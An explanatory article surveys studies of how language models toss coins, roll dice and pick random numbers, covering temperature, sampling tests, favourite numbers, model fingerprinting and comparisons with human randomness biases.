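# Coin tosses, dice and base rates in language models, and what their errors say about world models

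## What would count as a fair toss by a language model?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. For several years researchers have been asking models to toss coins, roll dice and pick random numbers, and the results are often lopsided. Some models return "heads" every time. This matters because people now use models for jobs that depend on chance, such as standing in for survey respondents or writing exam questions whose right answers should fall evenly on A, B, C and D. The lopsided results have also become evidence in a wider dispute about whether language models contain any coherent picture of the world. A model has no coin, so a "fair" toss has to be defined in terms of the probabilities it computes and the words it produces.

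### From text to a drawn word

*LLMs Unplugged* (2026), a set of teaching materials from the Australian National University, has learners build a language model on paper. They fill in a grid that counts which words follow which, then roll dice to pick each next word at random, with the odds set by the counts.

Real models keep this division of labour. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the form that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives, the probability of token *i* is

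$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

where *z* stands for the raw scores, *K* for the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *T* for the temperature, a setting that the user or provider chooses. These are the model's next-word probabilities. A random number generator outside the network draws one token according to them, the software adds that token to the text, and the cycle starts again.

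A toss is therefore fair only if the network puts equal probability on heads and tails and the drawing step preserves that balance. If the probabilities are unequal, drawing at random still favors the likelier side. Van Koevering and Kleinberg stress this point in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* because people often assume that a program that draws its words at random must be able to toss a coin.

Could a higher temperature repair the odds? Take a model that gives heads 90% and tails 10% at temperature 1, and ignore every other word. The odds are 9 to 1. Dividing both scores by *T* raises those odds to the power 1/*T*, with these results:

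| Temperature | Odds of heads to tails | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.25 to 1 | 55% |

As the temperature rises, the share falls towards 50% but doesn't reach it at any finite temperature, because 9 raised to any positive power is more than 1. Very high temperatures are also impractical, because they make the many thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary more likely. Above a temperature of 1.5, Van Koevering and Kleinberg got so much random text that they could no longer find a coin toss in it. Within the usable range, the gains were small. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave heads in 90% of single tosses at temperature 1 and 86% at 1.5.

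Many models start from odds far more uneven than 9 to 1. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The options' raw scores differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. Bringing the odds to 70/30 would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface accepts at most 2. Temperature doesn't help when the model favours the wrong option. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Chinese model from 2024, and its next-word probability for heads was 67.8%. A higher temperature can bring that figure down towards 50% but never below it.

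Two other settings, top-*p* and top-*k*, restrict the draw to the most likely tokens, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains. Top-*p* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9 at temperature 1, the coin in the table would come up heads every time. The share of heads is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings, and outsiders often do not know them for current commercial models. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), which queried GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other systems on 1 September 2026, lists the providers' default settings as unknown.

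### Base models and tuned models

Developers train a modern language model in stages with different aims. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) describes this stage as distribution estimation, meaning that a perfect base model would reproduce the frequencies of its training text, including those of whatever people write after "the coin landed on". Developers then train the base model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and usually also with rewards for responses that people prefer or that solve a problem. This produces a tuned model, the kind that answers in a chat window. Each reward applies to a single response, and Wagner and Abend point out that the reward is highest when the model puts all the probability on the best response, although developers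 usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the base model.

An experimenter can simply ask a tuned model to flip a coin, but a base model may not follow the request. Jang and colleagues therefore included three worked question-and-answer pairs in the base model's prompt, because otherwise a model that didn't understand the task would appear unable to toss a coin.

### Four ways to measure the odds

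Researchers who report that a model "cannot toss a coin" may have measured any of four things.

The most direct is the next-word probability itself, read from the network before any draw. It needs no repetition and has no sampling noise. It does need care about where to look, because a model may spread its probability over "heads", "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads". *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), which read such probabilities from GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model in ten scenarios of chance, ended each prompt with an instruction to respond only with the result. *BayesBench* (2026) allows only the letters A and B as answers and swaps which letter stands for heads, so that a liking for the letter A does not pass for a liking for heads. A model that writes out its reasoning first is harder to measure. By the time it comes to the answer, the reasoning may already have named a side, and the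 probability at that spot will be close to 0 or 1 whatever the overall odds were. The quantity of interest is then the one that Arabi and colleagues define, the total probability of all the responses that end in heads:

$$\pi(\text{heads}) = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{outcome}(y)=\text{heads}} P(y)$$

Nobody can compute that sum over every possible text, so we estimate it from many independent calls, which are separate requests for one toss each, with no memory between them. When the answer is a single word and the software draws from the full distribution at temperature 1, independent calls and next-word probabilities should agree except for sampling noise. Real services add other variation. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, list silent model updates and numerical rounding among the reasons why identical requests return different results. *Introducing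 Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) describes how outputs can differ even at temperature zero, where the software should always take the most likely token.

In batch generation, the model writes many tosses in one answer, so each toss depends on the ones before it. A model that always starts with heads and then alternates would produce exactly 500 heads if asked for 1,000 tosses in one answer, but 1,000 heads if asked 1,000 times for one toss. Comparing the same position across many batches would reveal this pattern. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) made this comparison with random numbers and found that batches could be reasonably close to a uniform target even when their first values, collected over repeated runs, did not follow it.

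A stated probability is a number that the model writes, such as "50%" in reply to a question about the chance of heads. The model samples it token by token, like any other text, but the number is a claim about the coin. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats stated probability separately from next-word probability. This distinction is useful because a model can write "50%" just by repeating a fact found in many texts. A model that puts nearly all of its next-word probability on "50" when asked for the odds can still put nearly all of it on "heads" when asked for a toss.

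GPT-4o did much the same in the experiments of Jang and colleagues. When asked to toss a fair coin in 200 independent calls, it gave the same side 97.5% of the time. Ten lists of 20 tosses came within 4.5 percentage points of an even split. When the model wrote down the probabilities and an ordinary software library did the tossing, the result was within 2 points. A second toss was enough to remove the bias in a separate run, where lists of one toss missed an even split by 45 points and lists of two matched it exactly. Whether the model passes therefore depends on whether the test uses lists or single calls, and a result from one does not carry over to the other. A simulated survey that makes one call per respondent, for example, depends on single draws.

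### How many tosses a verdict needs

Even a perfect coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time, so researchers need a rule for telling bias from luck. The usual one is a goodness-of-fit test. For outcomes that one can count, the chi-square test takes each outcome's observed count *O* and expected count *E* and adds up the mismatches:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

For numbers on a continuous scale, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test similarly measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Either test yields a p-value, which is the probability that a fair process would produce a mismatch at least this large, not the probability that the model is fair.

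Jang and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Flash, a newer Google model, and its 200 single tosses split about 111 to 89. That gives a chi-square of 2.42 and a p-value of about 0.12, so a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven in roughly one run out of eight. When asked for a coin flip without a target probability, GPT-4o returned heads 85% of the time, with a p-value near 2 × 10⁻²⁵, which is too small to attribute to chance.

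The Gemini result does not demonstrate bias, but 200 tosses are too few to be strong evidence of fairness. If the model's true odds were 55/45, a test of 200 tosses would detect the bias less than a third of the time at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Detecting it 80% of the time (80% power) would take about 780 tosses. Two hundred are enough to detect a 60/40 bias reliably, and many models are far more biased than that, which is why small experiments have still found so much bias.

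Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, used 1,000 draws for each model and target, once as a batch and once as independent calls. They also set a stricter threshold, 0.01, because a large sample can make a trivial deviation significant. At that size and threshold, a test would detect a 55/45 coin about 72% of the time. With 20,000 tosses, a 51/49 coin would usually fail even at the customary threshold, though it is good enough for most purposes. A pass or fail result therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of distance from the target. A common choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and target probabilities. For a fair coin, this is how far the share of heads lies from 50%. Even a perfect coin tossed 200 times misses by 2.8 points on average, so Arabi and colleagues subtract the expected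 miss before they judge a model.

None of these figures depends on the order of the tosses. A thousand tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails have a chi-square of zero, the best possible score, though nobody would call them random. The p-value also assumes that the tosses are independent, which is false in a batch because the model conditions each toss after the first on the earlier ones. A good count in a batch is evidence that the model can write a balanced list, but other tests are needed to tell whether the list resembles chance.

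### Why a coin bears on world models

A world model is an internal representation of things and how they behave, which a system uses to predict or act. A chess program has a small one if it keeps the board in memory and works out how each move would change it. It is hard to test whether language models have anything comparable or only statistics about wording, because answers to most questions about the world depend on a mix of knowledge, reasoning, luck and phrasing.

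A coin removes much of that mixture. The right answer is exact, and finding it takes no long calculation or obscure fact. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) uses coins for a related reason. When a coin's bias is unknown, one can calculate exactly what an ideal reasoner should believe after each toss and compare the model with that. But "heads" is a correct answer to any single request for a toss, so errors can appear only across a run of answers, and a model answering in independent calls has no access to its other answers.

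The request is also ambiguous. "Flip a fair coin", the wording of Van Koevering and Kleinberg, sounds like an instruction to simulate a toss. *BayesBench* describes the task to the model as predicting flips, and guessing heads every time is as good a way to predict a fair coin as any other. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) presents the same coin both as a document to continue and as a question for an assistant, and in a document the most likely next word depends on what people tend to write. Wagner and Abend argue that these tasks call for different probabilities, so a model that fails as a simulator may be doing one of the other tasks well.

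## What happens when models are asked to draw random numbers?

The first systematic tests used numbers rather than coins. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT for uniformly distributed numbers between 0 and 1 and plotted 510 answers, which were far from uniform. Their main experiment used models whose next-word probabilities they could read. These were four sizes of LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta released in 2023, and Alpaca-7B, a tuned version of the smallest LLaMA. The prompt was written as the start of a numbered list of random numbers, with up to ten genuine examples filled in. They measured single draws by reading off the probability of every two-decimal number from 0.00 to 0.99, and lists by letting the model continue with ten numbers of its own.

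Only the two largest models came close to a uniform distribution, and only for single draws with at least one example in the prompt. Their error was then less than a tenth of the error of a distribution picked at random. The test was lenient because it scored only the first digit after the decimal point, so a model could have written 0.42 for every number in the 0.40s without increasing its measured error. The models did worse on lists than on single draws, and the smaller ones became so repetitive in longer lists that the researchers limited lists to ten numbers.

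The examples reduced the error, but apparently not by teaching the model the odds. In a variant with zeros and ones, the prompt specified 75% zeros while the examples contained 75% ones. The error was only slightly higher than with correct examples, and it still fell as more misleading examples were added.

In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on everyday scenarios. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Vicuna to write 100 draws in a single answer. One prompt asked for 100 rolls of a die, another for 100 answers of "0" or "1" with odds of 30 to 70, and a third for hourly births in a place that averages three an hour. A list passed if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value above 0.01. Claude 2.1 had the highest pass rate, 55%, on dice rolls when the prompt also asked which distribution the sequence followed. None of the lists of births passed.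 Yet most of the models named the right distribution more than 80% of the time when asked, and GPT-4 wrote correct code for drawing from it every time.

The dice results are somewhat doubtful because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes a continuous scale, and a die has only six values. If Gu and colleagues compared the rolls with a continuous uniform distribution from 1 to 6, even a perfectly balanced list of 100 rolls would fail, with a p-value of about 0.007. They report average p-values between 0.003 and 0.012 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which is about what reasonably balanced rolls would produce in that comparison.

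Gu and colleagues concluded that models understand distributions but struggle to sample from them. Zhao and colleagues later read the same results as a hint that leading models can approximate the target distributions. The disagreement comes partly from the design. The model gives all 100 draws in one answer, which can make it look successful. With so few draws, the test rejects a list only if its cumulative distribution differs from the target by about 16 percentage points somewhere. The model can also balance the counts as it writes the list, even if 100 separate calls might have returned the same number nearly every time.

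### Eleven models and fifteen targets

Zhao and colleagues therefore ran both versions on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, at temperature 1 and without top-*p* truncation. Each model made 1,000 draws per version from each of 15 target distributions, so the independent version alone took 165,000 calls. The three simplest targets were a coin with odds of 70/30, a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 and the standard bell curve. The hardest included the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that it has no mean.

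Besides the pass-or-fail tests, they report the Wasserstein-1 distance. One can picture the draws as a heap of sand along the number line, and the target as another heap of the same size. The distance is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn the first heap into the second. For numbers on a line it equals the area between the two cumulative curves:

$$W_1(\hat\mu_N, P) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left| F_N(x) - F_P(x) \right| dx$$

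Here $F_N(x)$ is the share of the *N* draws that are at most *x*, and $F_P(x)$ is the corresponding share under the target *P*. For a coin with outcomes 0 and 1, the two functions differ only between 0 and 1, so the distance is the gap between the observed and target shares of ones.

| Model | Targets passed in a batch (of 15) | Targets passed in independent calls (of 15) | 70/30 coin: distance in a batch | 70/30 coin: distance in independent calls |
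|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 | under 0.001 | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
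| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

In batches, the median model passed one of the 15 targets (7%) and the best passed six (40%). In independent calls, ten of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the 70/30 coin.

The results for that coin are the easiest to interpret. A model that always gives the likelier outcome returns 100% ones instead of 70%, a distance of 0.30. Six models have distances of 0.31 or 0.32, slightly above 0.30 probably because the comparison used a random reference sample in which ones happened to make up about 68%. A model that returned only 36 to 38% ones would have the same distance, but it is unlikely that all six did. Gemma's distance also stayed at 0.32 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, as expected if it never returned the less likely outcome. So these six models gave the likelier outcome practically every time. By the same arithmetic,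 Qwen3 gave it about 97% of the time and Mistral about 95%, so eight of the 11 models gave it about 95% of the time or more.

A batch of tosses with the right proportions is weak evidence that a model can draw at random. For the same coin, GPT-4o's batch missed the target by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while 1,000 tosses of a real coin with those odds miss by a little over one point on average. GPT-4o had written a list with the right proportions, but in single calls it returned almost all ones.

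A model that answered 0.5 every time would be at a distance of 0.25 from the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. In independent calls, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 did worse, with distances of 0.28, 0.34 and 0.51. The other eight models had distances between 0.15 and 0.20.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that sampling gets steadily worse as the distributions become more complex, but their evidence for this is weaker. The Wasserstein-1 distance is in the units of the target, so the same failure produces a larger distance on a wider distribution. A model that always answered with the median would score 0.25 on the uniform target but about 2.4 on the chi-square distribution they used. For the Cauchy distribution, the theoretical distance is infinite, and the reported figure depends on which extreme values the reference sample happened to contain. Pass rates don't have these problems.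 Across all models, batches passed 11 of 33 tests on the three simple targets, 1 of 44 on the middle group and 6 of 88 on the hardest. The models clearly did better on the simple targets, but the pass rate didn't fall further between the middle group and the hardest.

They conclude more broadly that language models "lack a functional internal sampler". This wording is slightly odd, because the software around the network does the drawing. The network only has to supply suitable probabilities, and the independent calls show that it fails to do so for nearly every target.

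The batch advantage reverses what Renda and colleagues found three years earlier, when single draws beat lists. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in many ways. Renda and colleagues mostly used base models, which continued a list that already contained examples, whereas Zhao and colleagues used chat models without examples. A base model continuing a list of random numbers should spread its probability over many continuations, while a chat model asked for one number only has to produce an acceptable answer.

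The failure also occurs in practical work. Zhao and colleagues had six of the models each write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per call, and told them to spread the correct answers evenly across A, B, C and D.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 46.8% | 35.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2% | 32.9% | 42.9% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.9% | 28.2% | 36.8% | 18.1% |
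| Qwen3-32B | 21.8% | 35.6% | 31.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.6% | 42.3% | 22.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5% | 27.7% | 54.6% | 13.2% |

A student who knew no medicine would score 55% on the GPT-OSS exam by answering C to every question. Doing the same on DeepSeek's questions, the most balanced of the six sets, would still score 37%. A model writing one question per call cannot see the others, so it could follow an instruction to balance the answer positions only by choosing each position at random. The models also failed to match census proportions for people's sex and ethnicity that a prompt gave them.

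### Does the error grow with more draws?

Zhao and colleagues report that the Wasserstein-1 distance for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 rose as the number of draws increased from 50 to 2,000, both in batches and in independent calls. This is possible for batches, because a long list can drift. The claim about independent calls cannot be right as it stands. Calls with the same prompt and settings should all be draws from one fixed distribution, so the expected distance cannot grow with the number of draws.

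The proof is short. Take *N* + 1 draws and leave out each one in turn, which gives *N* + 1 smaller sets of *N* draws. The cumulative curve of the full set is the average of the curves of the smaller sets. The gap between an average curve and the target is never larger than the average of the separate gaps, so

$$W_1(\hat\mu_{N+1}, P) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N+1} W_1(\hat\mu_{N}^{(-i)}, P)$$

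where the superscript marks the set without draw *i*. Each smaller set is itself a sample of *N* independent draws. Taking expectations on both sides shows that the expected distance after *N* + 1 draws is at most the expected distance after *N*. It falls towards a floor, the distance between the model's own distribution and the target. Zhao and colleagues give a formula with the same floor in their methods section, and their reported drift conflicts with it.

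The drift might be luck. The theorem concerns the average over many repetitions, and a single series can start unusually close to the target before its distance rises to its long-run level. With two models and two targets, that would not be surprising. Stray values might also explain the drift. Suppose a model asked for draws from a bell curve around 0 returns a number in the thousands once in 1,000 calls. Most short series would miss it and most long ones would contain it, so the distance in a typical series would jump as the series got longer. The expected distance would still not grow, because it also counts the rare short series in which the stray number makes the distance very large. The calls may also not have shared one distribution, for instance because the provider changed the model or its servers during the experiment. Repeating the whole series several times, in shuffled order,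 would help to separate these explanations.

Some of the reported deterioration occurs because a larger sample makes even an unchanged error more significant. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, June 2026) set 448 tasks, including named distributions, short random programs, shuffled lists and stories about chance, and made 100 independent calls for each. A model passes a task if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of at least 0.0001. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the tasks with two draws, 77% with ten and under 5% with 100. At that threshold, ten draws fail only if the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and the target's is roughly 70 percentage points, while 100 draws fail at about 22. A model that always returned the target's median would have a gap of 50 points, so it would pass with ten draws and fail with 100.

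The benchmark also covers newer models than Zhao and colleagues tested, and these newer models do no better. The best score on 100 draws was 32.6%, for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super, while a standard Python random number generator passed every task. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 23.9%, but its successor GPT-5.4 scored only 15.2%. That was below Qwen3.5-2B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. GPT-4o also beat GPT-5.2 in Zhao and colleagues' batch tests, so models have improved at other skills without getting better at sampling, at least when they answer directly.

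Abaskohi and colleagues switched off reasoning for these scores. When they let four models reason at length before answering, on the text and code tasks only, pass rates rose by 0 to 3.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B was the only model that didn't improve. Its reasoning included many different numbers, but it repeatedly gave the same answer.

### Favourite numbers

When single draws go wrong, a few values usually come up too often. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls and got 42 in 78% of them. For a number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and for a letter of the alphabet, it returned G in 47%. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o returned 37 in 52% of calls. The most common answers from tuned models in five other families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

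Counting a model's answers can't show whether they cluster on a few numbers because of the network's probabilities or because of the sampling step. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, settled this for 18 lines of openly available models by computing the probability of every possible answer. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that spell the number by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the probability of "1" would include every answer that begins with 1, such as 17. The concentration was already in the network's probabilities. Cutting off unlikely tokens with a top-*p* of 0.95 changed the distribution for numbers from 1 to 30 by a median of only 3.5 percentage points. In one test of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 17 had a probability of 99.96% in that range.

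The tuned models agree less as the range grows. Ansari tested most of them with two prompt formats, for a total of 33 combinations of model and format. In 30 of them, the most probable answer from 1 to 5 was 3, and in 28, the most probable answer from 1 to 10 was 7. The most common top answer from 1 to 100 was 42, but it ranked first in fewer than half of the combinations.

Tuned models almost never returned the first or last number of the range, and from 1 to 100 they almost never returned a multiple of 10. In the exam questions of Zhao and colleagues, the correct answers were also concentrated in the middle positions. A and D together held between 18% and 35% of them instead of half. Nobody has tested whether the two patterns share a cause.

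People have favourites too. Ansari cites a study by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. In that study and three earlier ones combined, 28.4% of 1,770 people said 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, and so rule out the ends of the range, perhaps the midpoint, and digits that belong to an obvious series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Tuned models fit part of this account, since they avoid the ends and, in the range up to 100, mostly favour odd numbers. But they don't avoid the midpoint, and they do avoid round numbers, which the account doesn't cover. They also concentrate on a single number far more than people do, with GPT-4o giving 7 nearly every time.

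### Favourite numbers as a fingerprint

Models have different favourites, which can help to identify them. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) turns this into a test that customers can use to check whether a reseller is giving them the model they pay for. In July 2026, Bruckner used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, to give 165 models ten trivial tasks, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The tasks included tossing a coin and naming a random number, letter, colour or city. Most models answered each of the resulting 40 questions 30 times at temperature 1, and the expensive ones answered 15 times. The 326,047 answers cost about $34 in total.

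When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. Across all models and questions, the most common answer typically made up 71% of responses. The median entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was 1 bit, the same as for one toss of a fair coin, while a uniform choice among 100 numbers has 6.6 bits. Thirty answers can have at most 4.9 bits, so the small sample explains some of this gap, but not most of it.

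Several models share 42 as their favourite number, so Bruckner uses a model's answer distributions on all 40 questions as its fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them over the questions. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14, and the answers of two different models by 0.46. A customer must choose a cut-off between "same" and "different". At the cut-off where both kinds of mistake are equally frequent, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of substitutes. With only eight questions, or about 120 one-word answers, the error rate was 10.6%.

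In one such test, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, differed from an openly available Qwen3 model by 0.141, no more than a typical model differs from itself. Bruckner presents this as a statistical match and makes no claim about anyone's intentions.

The fingerprint has limits, which also apply to the other studies of favourite numbers. Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, because their final answer comes from a different process. The same model can also answer differently depending on the provider. In ten of 34 comparisons between two providers of the same model, the difference was larger than in the closest 5% of comparisons between different models. A small Llama model differed by 0.72 between two hosts, though compressed or updated weights would be innocent explanations. So a favourite number is a property of a model as served by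 a particular company, on a particular date and with a particular prompt. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of its answers in the experiment of Jang and colleagues, but in Bruckner's, 42 shared the lead with 37 and 57.

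## Do the tosses that models write look random, or human?

A list of tosses can have as many heads as tails and still not look random, because the order matters too. For decades, psychologists have studied order by asking people to make up coin tosses, and people make consistent mistakes. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their lists might contain the same mistakes.

### How people invent coin tosses

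The usual measure of order is the alternation rate, the share of tosses that differ from the toss before. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, compute it from the number of runs, a run being an unbroken stretch of one side. A sequence of *n* tosses with *r* runs changes sides *r* − 1 times and had *n* − 1 chances to do so, so the rate is

$$P(A) = \frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

A fair coin switches between heads and tails at an average rate of 0.5. In the experiments that Falk and Konold collected, people who wrote sequences of 10 to 300 tosses switched at average rates between 0.56 and 0.61. People also think such sequences look the most random. When Falk had people rate sequences of 21 symbols in 1975, the ratings peaked at a switching rate of 0.6. Someone who switches too often writes few long runs and usually keeps the number of heads too close to half.

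People also tend to start their made-up sequences with heads. Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti (2014), in *Heads or tails?*, found in several existing data sets that about 80% of people do so, although naming tails first in the instructions can reverse the bias. They also had 175 people predict ten tosses. According to The New Republic's *The Science of Explaining Heads or Tails*, 79% began with heads, and offering some participants money for correct guesses made no difference.

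These figures vary with the experiment. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) analysed 21,975 strings of eight tosses written by 471 online workers. The workers alternated only 52.7% of the time and began with heads in only 57% of strings. Each had to write up to 50 strings, and the researchers warned that they would pay only for strings that a computer could not confidently recognise as human. They also excluded anyone who repeated a string more than five times. These conditions probably brought the results closer to chance, and Falk and Konold cite other work in which people did better when the instructions were more motivating. A model's tosses can therefore look human when compared with one data set but not with another.

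Psychologists disagree about the cause. Falk and Konold think that people look for a short description of a sequence and call it random if they can't find one. "Heads, then seven tails" is a short description, while an irregular mixture has to be spelled out toss by toss. Other theories start from memory. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* describes one by Hahn and Warren, in which a person can hold only the last few tosses in mind. About 52% of fair 20-toss sequences never contain four heads in a row, but only 25% never contain three heads followed by tails, even though both patterns have a 1 in 16 chance of starting at any given toss. The difference arises because streaks of heads cluster, so a run of five heads contains four in a row twice. Someone who has seen many short sequences could reasonably come to think long runs are rare.

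### The same task for six models

Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave models the psychologists' task in experiments first released in 2024 and since extended. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 3 and 3.1, Gemma 2 and a small Qwen model. The prompts were "Flip a coin", "Flip 20 coins", and the same requests with the word "fair". Gemma replied that it could not flip coins, so the researchers asked it to simulate the flips. They repeated each request at temperatures from 0 to 1.5.

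The table gives the share of heads when the prompt specified fair coins. "First of 20" is the opening toss of a 20-toss list.

| Model | Single toss, temperature 0 | Single toss, temperature 1 | Single toss, temperature 1.5 | First of 20, temperature 1 | First of 20, temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 90% | 86% | 100% | 91% |
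| GPT-4 | 65% | 89% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 81% | 81% | 74% | 94% | no figure |

Most of these figures are above the 80% that Bar-Hillel and colleagues found in people, and all are above the 57% for the online workers. GPT-4's mixed answers at temperature 0 may reflect the hidden variation in commercial services.

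The "80% of people" figure comes from many people who each made one first toss, whereas the model's figure comes from one system answering the same request repeatedly. If 80% of people always said heads and 20% always said tails, the group would match a model that says heads 80% of the time, even though no person in it would vary their answer as the model does.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg cut the rest of each list into overlapping stretches of eight tosses to compare it with the human data. A stretch of eight tosses can switch between heads and tails up to seven times, so a fair coin averages 3.5 switches. A person with an alternation rate of 60% would average 4.2, and the online workers averaged 3.7. Most of the models averaged about five, a rate of about 71%, even at the higher temperatures. At temperature 0, GPT-4 often switched all seven times.

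The gap was smaller in a separate run at temperature 1, where the prompt asked for just letters separated by spaces. GPT-4's alternation rate was 0.68, and small versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both had a rate of 0.65. How much the models exaggerate the human habit therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording.

Long runs were correspondingly rare. A fair coin lands all heads in one out of eight sets of three tosses, but the models almost never wrote three heads in a row. Too many of their eight-toss stretches had exactly four heads, and too few had very many or very few. Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 favoured tails at low temperatures after opening with heads, and it occasionally wrote runs of five or more.

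The researchers discarded answers with fewer than ten readable tosses and asked again. They discarded 40% of GPT-3.5's answers at temperature 0 and 81% at 1.5, the highest temperature, often because the model explained that it had no coin. They also discarded 80% of Llama 3.1's answers at 1.5, where its text tended to become incoherent. The results at 1.5 therefore describe only a minority of what these two models wrote.

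### One list, counted

One of GPT-4's answers to "Flip 20 fair coins" at temperature 1.5 was

HTHHTTHTTHHTTTHHTHHT

The list has 12 runs, so it changes sides 11 times out of a possible 19. This alternation rate of 0.58 is almost exactly the human average. The list contains ten heads and ten tails, and its longest run is three tails.

None of this would be strange in a single list. About a third of fair lists change sides at least 11 times out of a possible 19, 18% have exactly ten heads, and about 23% have no run longer than three. The bias becomes visible only when list after list has the same features. Another of GPT-4's answers to the same prompt changed sides 13 times, again with exactly ten heads and no run longer than three.

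### Guessing the eighth toss

To look for patterns beyond alternation, Van Koevering and Kleinberg predicted each eighth toss from the seven before it. They used LASSO regression, which drops predictors that contribute little. The regression forecasts a probability of heads, and its error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. For a fair coin, the best forecast is always 0.5, which gives an error of 0.5², or 0.25. An error below 0.25 means that the tosses are predictable.

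These errors can be converted into rates of correct guesses. If every toss could be guessed correctly with probability *q*, the best forecasts would have an error of *q*(1 − *q*). Llama 3's error of 0.149 therefore corresponds to guessing right about 82% of the time, and Llama 3.1's error of 0.248 to about 54%, little better than chance. Most of the models were more predictable than people, especially at low temperatures.

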